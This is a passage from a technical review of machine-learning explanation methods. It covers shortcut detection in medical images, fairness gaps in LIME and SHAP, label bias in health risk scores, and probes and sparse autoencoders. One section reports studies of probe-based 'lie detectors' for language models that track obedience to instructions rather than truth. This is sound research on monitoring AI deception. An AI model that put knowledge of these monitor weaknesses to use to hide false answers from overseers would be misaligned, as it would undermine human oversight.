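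Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose OSCAR, a method for finding shortcuts that people may be unable to see. It compares three models: the model under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their typical importance to each model. It then calculates how closely the tested model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after controlling for the balanced model's ranking. A high partial correlation suggests that the task alone doesn't explain why the tested model relies on regions that help predict the attribute.

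In one test, networks learned to identify hair colour from 10,000 faces that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the type of network and the choice of regions. It fell as the researchers added more of these rare combinations, as it should. Reducing the influence of the implicated regions raised one network's accuracy on its worst group from 21% to 75%. For chest radiographs, similar changes raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% and slightly lowered another's.

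OSCAR requires attribute labels for the images, enough balanced data to train the second model, and images aligned so that a given region shows the same thing in each. The model trained on balanced data may retain some of the shortcut, which would hide part of the problem. An auditor must also suspect a particular attribute before collecting labels for it.

Editing an image tests a model's dependence more directly. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a program that adds a chosen disease to a real chest radiograph, so that one can compare a model's predictions before and after the edit. For the six diseases they kept for the main tests, readers found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the edited images. Adding one disease raised the predictions for others in all four models tested. In one model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other disease by 20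 to 58 percentile points. Training a new model on both real and edited images reduced this effect and improved accuracy on most diseases at outside hospitals.

The edits added an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most other diseases, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in these images may therefore be correct. RoentMod also needs a named disease and a generator that can draw it convincingly.

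A tag or watermark is much easier to edit, because an analyst can paste it onto some images and cover it on others. Adebayo and colleagues did this to establish which of their models relied on the signal before they computed any heatmaps. A developer can use a saliency map to decide which marks to test, then add or remove each one and measure how much the predictions change. But if the shortcut is a faint trace of the scanner, the developer may never think to test it, and may need images of similar patients from a different scanner to discover the problem.

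## Unrepresentative samples, biased labels and missing variables

Image shortcuts come from how the images were collected. Tabular data on patients or loan applicants has similar problems, which can make an explanation misleading for one group of people even if it looks sound on average. The table lists five of these problems, using the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will become seriously ill.

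| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from a group | Only 5% of the patients are women | More women |
| A group sampled from the wrong range | The women in the data are all over 70 | Younger women |
| A relation that differs between groups | A high reading signals illness in men but health in women | A model that can treat the sexes differently |
| An omitted cause | Nobody recorded smoking | Recording it |
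| A label that measures the wrong thing | The label is the cost of treatment | A measure of illness |

If the hospital collects more data in the same way, it will reduce only the first problem. With 50 women among 1,000 patients, an average for women has a standard error more than four times that for men. Ten times as many patients would make both averages more precise.

More data would not help if the relation between a feature and the outcome differs between groups. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of a feature in men and falls by 1 in women, and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both sexes. If 90% of the patients are men, a linear model without sex as a feature has a slope of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A woman one unit above average gets a marginal Shapley score of 0.8. This score describes the model correctly but has the wrong sign for women. Balancing the sexes would lower the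 slope to 0, and the feature would then look irrelevant although it predicts the outcome in both sexes.

When a cause is missing from the data, features correlated with it take on its importance. If X₁ were missing in the two-feature example with ρ = 0.9, a model using X₂ alone would give X₂ a weight of 0.9 and a permutation importance of 1.62. Both values would be 0 if the data included X₁.

### Fidelity gaps between groups

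The *fidelity* of LIME's substitute model, or of a set of extracted rules, is the share of cases for which it gives the same prediction as the original model. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared fidelity between groups in data on income, intensive care, law students and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the overall average for disadvantaged groups. Balancing the groups when fitting the substitute narrowed some of these gaps but did not eliminate them.

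Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches a model's predictions, so it can be high even when the model is unfair or wrong. If a bank's model rejects every woman and accepts every man, the rule "reject women and accept men" has a fidelity of 100% for both sexes.

Equal fidelity can even give a false picture of how the model treats each group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap in approval rates between two groups differs between substitute and model by

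e₁ − e₀,

where e₁ and e₀ are the substitute's average errors in the two groups, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong rejections as negative. Suppose the model approves half of the men and half of the women, while the substitute approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If it disagrees with the model in 10% of cases for each sex, its fidelity is 90% for both, yet it suggests a 20-point advantage for men that the model does not give them. Errors in the opposite directions could hide a real advantage.

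### A simulation of four data problems

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested how properties of data create fidelity gaps. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, one of which they called disadvantaged. Group membership and a feature C both affect another feature, L, and L and C determine the probability of a yes/no outcome. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without group membership as a feature, and explained the predictions with LIME.

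They then changed one property at a time. In one test, they reduced the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 50% to 5%. In another, they removed that group's training cases with low values of L, until the remaining values covered only 20% of the range in the test data. In a third, they changed how L affects the outcome in the disadvantaged group until the effect had the opposite sign to the effect in the other group. The table gives the difference in LIME's fidelity between the groups, in percentage points, under the most extreme setting of each test.

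| Problem | Logistic regression, without group | Logistic regression, with group | Neural network, without group | Neural network, with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of training cases | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 20% of the range | 0.05 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 4.46 |
| Opposite relation | 0.04 | 0.55 | 27.63 | 5.92 |

In a fourth test, they left C out of the model. When C had a strong direct effect on the outcome, omitting it raised the neural network's gap from 0.09 to 1.55 points but hardly changed the logistic regression's. According to the paper's overview, neural networks had the largest gap in every test, but in its detailed results the 1.6-point gap for group size is logistic regression's.

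In the first two tests, the true relation between features and outcome is the same in both groups. A model trained without group as a feature can therefore learn the relation from the larger or better-sampled group. A model given that feature can fit a different relation to the few or unusual cases from the disadvantaged group, which probably explains the larger gaps.

The gap of almost 28 points probably also arises because a neural network can learn a different relation for each group, which LIME has to approximate with a linear model. The network can largely infer the group from the two features, since L − 0.3C in that simulation is close to 0 in one group and close to 0.7 in the other. The test also made the groups' outcome rates differ more, so the gap does not measure the effect of the opposite relation alone.

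The smallest fidelity gap in the table, 0.04 points, belongs to a logistic regression that cannot represent opposite relations. LIME reproduced this model almost equally well for both groups because the model is simple. An auditor who looked only at fidelity gaps would prefer this model, even though the difference in its own accuracy between the groups grew.

### Where the Adult data disagreed

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the tests on Adult, a US census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted women's incomes more accurately. Several results went the other way:

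- When sex was a feature, widening the range of working hours among men in the training data from 20% to 100% of the test range raised the neural network's gap from 0.50 to 2.93 points. In the simulation, better coverage lowered it.
- Leaving sex out of the neural network lowered the gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points. In the simulation with opposite relations, leaving the group out raised it.
- Leaving out nationality, which the researchers treat as a direct cause of income, lowered the gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points. In the simulation, omitting a cause raised it.

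The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the Adult results as consistent with the simulation's results on differing relations and omitted variables. The two settings are hard to compare because the models' accuracy differed between the sexes by about 13 points on Adult, but by less than 0.2 points in the simulation, and because the causal diagram for Adult is an assumption. The simulation shows that each data problem can produce a fidelity gap, but not which one produced the gap in Adult.

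An explanation can also change with little change in its fidelity. In tests on the Adult dataset, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that representing numerical features differently changed LIME's attributions, while the fit of its substitute model stayed almost constant.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applied six attribution methods to five language models and compared the explanations for sentences about men and women on seven measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes. In 54.8% of all combinations, the difference was also at least modest in size.

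The differences persisted in models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the differences. But the task on those pairs was to identify the gender, so the two sexes were also the two labels. A model could learn to answer "female" when it finds "she" and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change the prediction and deleting "he" would not, so even a faithful method would score differently on the two sentences. On a given model, the faithfulness differences often had the same direction for all six methods. Dhaini and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction depends more on the model than on the method.

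A method can also appear to fail on one group because that group's cases differ from the others. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined 1,345 mammograms that showed cancer. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours because it looks white, as many tumours do. The brightest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell on or near the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Chance does not explain this gap, because a randomly chosen point would have fallen on or near the cancer slightly more often in dense breasts than in the others.

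Much of the gap arose because the two groups had different kinds of cancer. Clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located poorly, made up 59% of the cancers in dense breasts and 32% of those in other breasts. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases reduced the gap from 14 to about 8 percentage points, and it was no longer significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

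Whether to adjust depends on why the groups differ. If dense tissue hides solid tumours, so that radiologists find mainly calcium specks, adjusting removes part of the real effect of density. In dense breasts, the classifiers were also less accurate and relied less on the cancer. Some maps that missed the cancer may therefore have correctly shown what the classifiers relied on.

Another gap can arise when a language model turns attributions into text. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the three largest SHAP scores behind an unfavourable decision and asked for an explanation the person could understand. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it associated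 more experience with better outcomes. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the model correctly described the direction of the most important feature's effect for 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

Hiding sex and age from the language model does not prevent such errors, because work experience triggers them. Using a better model did prevent them, as the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant group differences in faithfulness. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given applicants' race, 38% of its law school rejection explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a statement that race or gender had played no part. The explanations had a word limit, so these disclaimers took up space, and non-white applicants learned less about the other features in their file.

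### Deleting a protected attribute

Developers often remove a protected attribute, such as race or sex, before training as a precaution. The model then cannot respond to that attribute, so the attribute's marginal attribution is exactly zero. But other features can still contain information about it, as with the earlier network that had learned not to depend on sex.

Suppose past loan officers added d points to the scores of one group and subtracted d from those of the other, a difference of 2d. Let A be 1 or −1 for the two equally large groups, and let P be a standardised measure of the applicant's postcode that has a correlation of ρ with A. If the other features are unrelated to both, a linear model trained on the officers' scores without A gives P the weight ρd. The average of P is ρ in one group and −ρ in the other, so the model's average predictions still differ by

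2ρ²d.

At ρ = 0.9, 81% of the original difference remains, although the attribution for A is zero. Several weaker proxies together can have the same effect.

Removing every proxy is rarely practical. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of parole decisions, where the number of previous offences may reflect racial bias in past policing but may also be relevant to the decision. Developers who try to remove everything that history has affected could end up with no data.

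### What an auditor should measure

The auditor needs the protected attribute to compare the model's outcomes between groups, even if the model never receives it. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* lists three common fairness criteria. *Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group. *Equal opportunity* requires the same rate among people who truly qualify, and *equalized odds* also requires equal rates among those who do not.

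Decisions can meet some of these criteria and not others. If 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a bank approves exactly those people, its decisions satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds but not demographic parity. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on the labels being right. Kusner and Loftus point out that discrimination by employers can make it harder for disabled people to repay loans, and comparing only the people who did repay would not reveal this.

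The auditor should also test how well the remaining features predict the protected attribute, and how much the model's predictions change when these features change together. Conditional Shapley values can give a deleted attribute credit through its proxies, but they do not show whether using a proxy is justified. Deciding that requires a causal argument and sometimes an experiment, such as submitting two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group.

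Auditors who compare explanations between groups still need these measurements. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call explanations fair if their distribution is the same across groups for people with the same task-relevant features. The lending model above meets this standard if postcode counts as task-relevant, yet it preserves most of the old discrimination. In the experiments in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), violations of equalized odds accounted for only about 6% of the variation in explanation differences between groups, so an auditor interested in both has to measure them separately.

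### A faithful explanation of the wrong label

American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the algorithm behind one such score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

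An algorithm used to select patients for extra help predicted the cost of their care instead of their illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures describe a single algorithm at one medical centre, though many health systems use similar tools.

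Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $700 on Black patients. For two patients with five conditions each, a perfect model of cost predicts $5,000 if the patient is White and $3,500 if the patient is Black. If a programme admits patients whose predicted cost is above $4,900, a Black patient needs at least eight conditions to qualify. An attribution method could describe this model without error, for example by attributing most of the prediction to last year's spending. The model's predictions would also be accurate when tested on new patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the real algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups.

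No analysis of the features, costs and model could have revealed the problem. Suppose two health systems have identical records. In one, Black patients cost less because they are healthier than White patients with the same recorded features, while in the other they are equally ill but receive less care. Training on either set of records gives the same model and the same attributions, however many patients there are. Distinguishing the two systems requires evidence from outside the training data, such as the signs of uncontrolled illness that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

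Averaging several records of each patient's costs would reduce random label noise, but it would not fix this problem. A better label would be a direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Even that may not be the right target, since *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the purpose of these programmes as finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and these may not be the sickest patients.

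### Class imbalance and balanced backgrounds

In many medical datasets, one label is much rarer than the other. This class imbalance affects explanations first through training, because the model has little information about the rare class. If 88 of 1,000 patients die, the estimated difference in average blood pressure between those who die and those who survive is only as precise as it would be with about 320 patients split evenly between the two groups. Hackstein and Bender argue in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) that this lack of information encourages models to rely on shortcuts.

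Developers often add artificial cases of the rare class before training. In a test on one credit dataset, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that this made the predicted probabilities less accurate but left the SHAP ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

Imbalance also enters through the background data, even when the model stays the same. In a linear model, the imbalance shifts the background mean μ in the marginal Shapley score β(x − μ). If a share p of the background cases died,

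μ = (1 − p)μ₀ + pμ₁,

where μ₀ is the mean among survivors and μ₁ the mean among those who died. Suppose these are 20 and 40 for a blood test, and each unit adds half a percentage point to the predicted risk. With p = 0.088, the background mean is 21.8, and a patient with a result of 27 gets a score of +2.6 points. With p = 0.5, the mean is 30 and the score is −1.5.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) recommend balancing both the background data and the data to be explained in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. They trained a neural network on 21 features of intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died, and explained its predictions with a version of SHAP for neural networks. They first used background data with the original death rate, then background data in which half the patients had died. They also tried balancing the set of patients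 whose predictions they explained.

With the original background, the researchers marked 14 scores that departed from the general trend, such as an age score that did not fit the usual rise in risk with age. Balancing the background removed 11 of these, and balancing the explained patients removed two more. The researchers regard the removed scores as errors caused by imbalance, but they had no correct scores to compare them with, and an unusual score can correctly reflect an interaction between features.

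As a second test, they trained new networks on only the highest-ranked features. The table shows the AUROC of these networks when both sets of data were unbalanced and when both were balanced.

| Features used | Unbalanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 13 | 0.827 | 0.826 |

The gains were small and mostly disappeared with more features. They came from explaining a single model on one dataset. Also, a ranking that helps select features for a new model does not necessarily describe the existing model better.

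The main objection to a balanced background is that it changes what the SHAP scores measure. In the blood-test example, +2.6 correctly compares the patient with the average admission, and −1.5 correctly compares the same patient with an artificial population in which half of all patients die. Liu and colleagues write that an unbalanced background probably leads SHAP to overestimate the scores of patients who die, but +2.6 is not an overestimate of −1.5, because the two scores measure different comparisons.

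Choosing the background also allows manipulation. In a linear model, a bank could reduce an applicant's SHAP score for any feature to zero by using only background cases with the same value of that feature. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a manipulated or heavily skewed background can substantially distort SHAP explanations. An auditor should therefore choose the background cases or at least know how the bank chose them. A hospital that wants to explain why a patient's risk is higher than that of a typical admission should use background cases with the same death rate as its actual admissions. To find out what separates the patient from survivors, it should use only survivors.

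## Probes, concept directions and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also study a neural network's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. The activations at any one layer form a vector h, often with thousands of entries.

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that predicts a property of the input from h, such as whether a sentence is true. A *concept direction* is a vector that points from the activations of examples without a concept towards those of examples with it. Researchers usually take either the weights of a linear probe or the difference between the average activations of the two groups. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any one input. Its decoder then rebuilds h as

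ĥ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where zᵢ is the value of latent i, dᵢ its direction and c a constant. Training makes |h − ĥ|² small while limiting the number of active latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, such as "French text". They often call latents "features", but latents are not input variables.

A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear probes can predict many properties even from networks with random weights.

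### Two sets of data

A probe, concept direction or SAE depends on both the data that trained the network and the second dataset from which a researcher collects activations to fit it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) varied both the network and the second dataset. It fitted probes for harmful requests to base models from four families and applied them to further-trained versions of those models. The probes ranked requests about as well as before, although the further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. Changing the prompts worsened their performance more, and on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

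Correlations in the network's training data, or in the data used to fit a probe, concept direction or SAE, can cause the method to merge two concepts. If the concepts nearly always occurred together in the network's training data, the network may represent both with one direction at a given layer, and no choice of fitting data will separate them there. An SAE that merges them would describe this network correctly. If the network has two directions and only the fitting data are correlated, less correlated examples can help separate the concepts.

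### A direction for two concepts

Suppose concepts A and B add separate directions a and b to the activations, and B occurs in 80% of the examples with A and 20% of those without it. The average activation is a + 0.8b in the first group and 0.2b in the second, apart from whatever the groups have in common. The difference is

a + 0.6b.

More examples of the same kind would estimate this vector more precisely but would not remove its 0.6b term. If a and b are perpendicular and of length 1, an example's score along this vector rises by 1 if it contains A and by 0.6 if it contains B.

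A fitted probe mixes the concepts to a different degree. If the activations also contain independent noise with standard deviation s in every direction, a least-squares probe's weight on b, as a fraction of its weight on a, is

0.6s² / (0.16 + s²),

where 0.16 is the variance of B within each group. The fraction is 0 without noise, 0.22 at s = 0.3 and 0.52 at s = 1. The probe relies on B because the activations record A imperfectly, just as a regression shifts weight from a badly measured cause to its proxy. A probe can also put weight on a suppressor, which the difference of averages ignores.

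Fitting on a different dataset can give a different direction for the same concept. If B occurred in 20% of the examples with A and 80% of those without it, the difference would be a − 0.6b. The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, would be 0.47. With two such correlated concepts instead of one, it would be 0.16.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared two explanations of a network that recognises 365 types of scene, one using concept labels from the ADE20k image collection and the other using labels from Pascal. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the ADE20k direction and the Pascal direction was only about 0.08, although the directions detected their concepts well within each collection. A method that labels single neurons gave 60 of 123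 neurons very different labels depending on the collection. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' contents explain the differences. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Sampling error may also contribute, since two halves of one collection can give different directions when the activations have many dimensions. The researchers recommend fitting concepts to images that resemble the network's training data. This makes the explanation relevant to the kind of inputs the network was trained on, but it can also reproduce the correlations in the training data.

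### What a probe's accuracy shows

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 concepts using only images that did not contain the concept. For horses, for example, they first fitted an ordinary probe to 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected images without horses that this probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to tell these from other images without horses. When tested on images with and without the concept, the second probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62.

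The result shows that a probe can reach high accuracy without examples of the concept. It is weaker evidence that the ordinary probes relied mostly on correlated content such as grass or fences. The first probe selected the second probe's examples, so the second probe indirectly learned some of what the first had learned from real horses. The two probes' directions would therefore be somewhat similar even if the first had learned only the concept.

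Researchers often check a probe by training it on random labels, which is called a control task. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes were highly accurate even on control tasks, which suggests that a probe can succeed through its own flexibility. It also warns that a probe restricted to a few neurons selects arbitrarily among correlated ones, as the Lasso does with correlated genes.

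In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether language models had answered medical questions correctly. Their AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77, and fell to an average of 0.49 when the researchers shuffled the correctness labels before training. The paper concludes that the probes rely on correctness and not on "spurious structure". The test cannot establish this, because shuffling the labels also removes their correlation with any other feature of the data. A probe that relied entirely on such a feature would show the same drop.

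Testing a probe on data from another source is more informative than testing it on data from the same source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency failed on other collections of learners' texts, apparently because they had relied on the language and topic of the texts.

### Lie detectors that follow obedience

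*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes meant to detect false answers from language models. Three models answered factual questions normally and then as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In these data, the instruction alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character instruction, where the true answer breaks character.

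Another test reversed the usual link between truth and following instructions. The instruction said to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe mostly ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Data used to fit the probe | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Truth disobeys |
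|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All of these probes did well when the instructions differed. Of the nine earlier probes in the full comparison, eight scored below 0.5 when telling the truth meant disobeying the instructions, and the ninth failed other tests.

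The researchers also fitted the new probe on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, including both possible answers and labelling each by whether it was true. The probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because this fitting data had broken that correlation. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because it had never been fitted to role-play.

Other correlations probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and on two similar tests, one for how likely an answer is and one for what a character privately believes. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

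### Concepts that always occur together

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it relies on examples where concept A occurs without concept B, or B without A, to separate them. Suppose A and B always occur together at a fixed strength, adding a + b to the activations. One latent with the direction a + b can reconstruct this sum exactly. So can two latents with directions a and b, or a + v and b − v for any vector v. Reconstruction error is zero in every case, so it can't be used to identify a and b, however many examples there are. The limit on active latents favours the single direction a + b, which needs one latent instead of two.

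If the strengths x and y vary independently, one latent is no longer enough, but many pairs still work because

xa + yb = x(a − tb) + (y + tx)b

for any t. The same identity applies when A occurs only together with a broader concept B, as potatoes do with food. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that in this case both latents can still be active on the right examples. The direction for the narrower concept remains ambiguous, which matters to anyone who wants to add or remove it.

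The pressure for few active latents can also keep the broader latent inactive when its concept is present. If the latent for potatoes has the direction a + b, it already represents food, so the food latent can stay at zero whenever potatoes appear. Reconstruction is still perfect, with one active latent instead of two. Shi and colleagues found that a latent for words beginning with S in the language model Gemma-2-2B was inactive on the word "short". Someone who looked only at the words that activate this latent would not notice that "short" was missing.

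### The wrong number of active latents

Concepts that only sometimes occur together can be separated in principle, but an SAE may still mix them if it can use too few latents per input. Suppose vectors a and b, each of length 1, represent concepts A and B, and only one latent can be active when A is present, adding the same vector each time. If B is also present in 80% of these cases, adding a leaves an average squared error of 0.8, while adding the mixture a + 0.8b leaves 0.16.

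*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used simulated activations with known concepts to show that an SAE with too few active latents can mix the directions of correlated concepts. In the smallest simulation, two of five concepts were active on average, and one concept was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five directions. Another SAE started at the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four concepts each gained a component of the first concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

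A larger simulation had 50 concepts, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE limited to five active latents had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit (4.88). When the limit is too low, the correct directions provably do not minimise the expected error, so more data would not help recover them. An SAE with 18 active latents also mixed concepts, although many of its latents were correct.

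These results undermine the common practice of choosing the SAE with the lowest error at a given sparsity. For real networks, nobody knows the right number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number at which the latents' directions overlap least. This was the true number in their simulations, and in Gemma-2-2B it was also the number at which probes that use a few latents performed best. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents, but the evidence from real networks is indirect.

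### Overlapping directions in handwritten digits

"Correlated" can also mean that two concepts have similar directions, whether or not they occur together. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one step. If directions a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.9, an input consisting of a alone has an overlap of 1 with a and 0.9 with b, so the latents for both may become active. Computing the latents in one step therefore favours nearly perpendicular directions.

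Their alternative, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, which selects the direction that best fits the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats with what is left. For the input a, it selects a and nothing remains for b. With 1,000 directions, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits more accurately than four ordinary types of SAE at every sparsity level tested. It tended to select whole-digit shapes first and then add pen strokes. Its directions overlapped more across the whole set, but those it selected for any one image overlapped less.

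MNIST has no list of true concepts, so the study cannot show that these directions are the right ones. Matching pursuit can also assign unequal coefficients to directions that contribute equally. With the same two directions and the input a + b, it assigns 1.9 to whichever direction it selects first and 0.19 to the other. Selecting directions one at a time also doesn't separate concepts that always occur together, since the single direction a + b still reconstructs them perfectly.

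### Changing the seed or the data

SAEs with different latents can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. In the language model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, SAEs with 32,000 latents shared 42%. When nine SAEs for Pythia were compared, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others.

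Longer training increased the overlap between the SAEs' latents, while larger SAEs overlapped less. Some unshared latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviations in legal citations, so a single SAE can miss concepts that another would find.

The unshared latents may matter less than you would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that they contribute little to reconstruction or to the network's predictions, and that together they tend to span the same small region of activation space from one seed to the next. In the identity above, for example, a − tb and b span the same plane for every t. A researcher can then describe the plane reliably without knowing which directions within it stand for concepts.

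Training SAEs on more data makes their latents more reproducible, but low reconstruction error takes much less data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from 5 million and 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents closely matched those in the reference. At 50 million, 29% did. They also prove that the latents converge with more data if, among other conditions, all the best solutions share the same directions. Concepts that always occur together violate that condition.

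Peng and colleagues got more favourable results with SAEs fitted to two models that turn texts into vectors. When the SAEs were fitted to different collections of text, 26% to 59% of their directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, an older way of finding directions. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents also appeared in every larger one. Common concepts were more likely to recur, so conclusions about rare ones depend most on the choice of texts.

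Agreement between SAEs does not show that they are correct. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) simulated data from 100 known directions. Paired latents from different ordinary SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57, but latents paired with the true directions averaged only 0.48. A version that learns its latents in a fixed order raised these averages to 0.66 and 0.81. But on Gemma-2-2B, the ordered version was more consistent across seeds only for its earlier latents.

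### Balanced examples, broken correlations and interventions

Balancing the fitting data removes the influence of concepts that a researcher can name. If B is equally common with and without A, the difference of averages is a alone. Weighting the examples can achieve this balance when all four combinations of A and B occur, but it makes the estimate less precise. If 400 of 500 examples with A also contain B, weighting those with and without B equally makes the 500 examples only as informative as 320. If A never occurs without B, weighting cannot help.

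Paired examples, such as two versions of a sentence that differ only in A, also cancel concepts that nobody has named if they stay the same within each pair. They do not cancel concepts that change along with A. The lie detector fitted to paired replies used the same prompt for both replies in a pair, but it still had the lowest score in the table when telling the truth meant disobeying.

Testing a probe on data where the correlation is broken can prove that it relies on the wrong concept, but passing is weaker evidence that it relies on the right one. The mixed direction a + 0.6b gives 1 to examples with only A and 0.6 to examples with only B, so without noise it would rank them perfectly despite responding to B. A stricter test adds B while keeping A the same and measures how much the score changes, which here is 0.6. Both tests require researchers to suspect a specific concept in advance,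 as did the concept-based method in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

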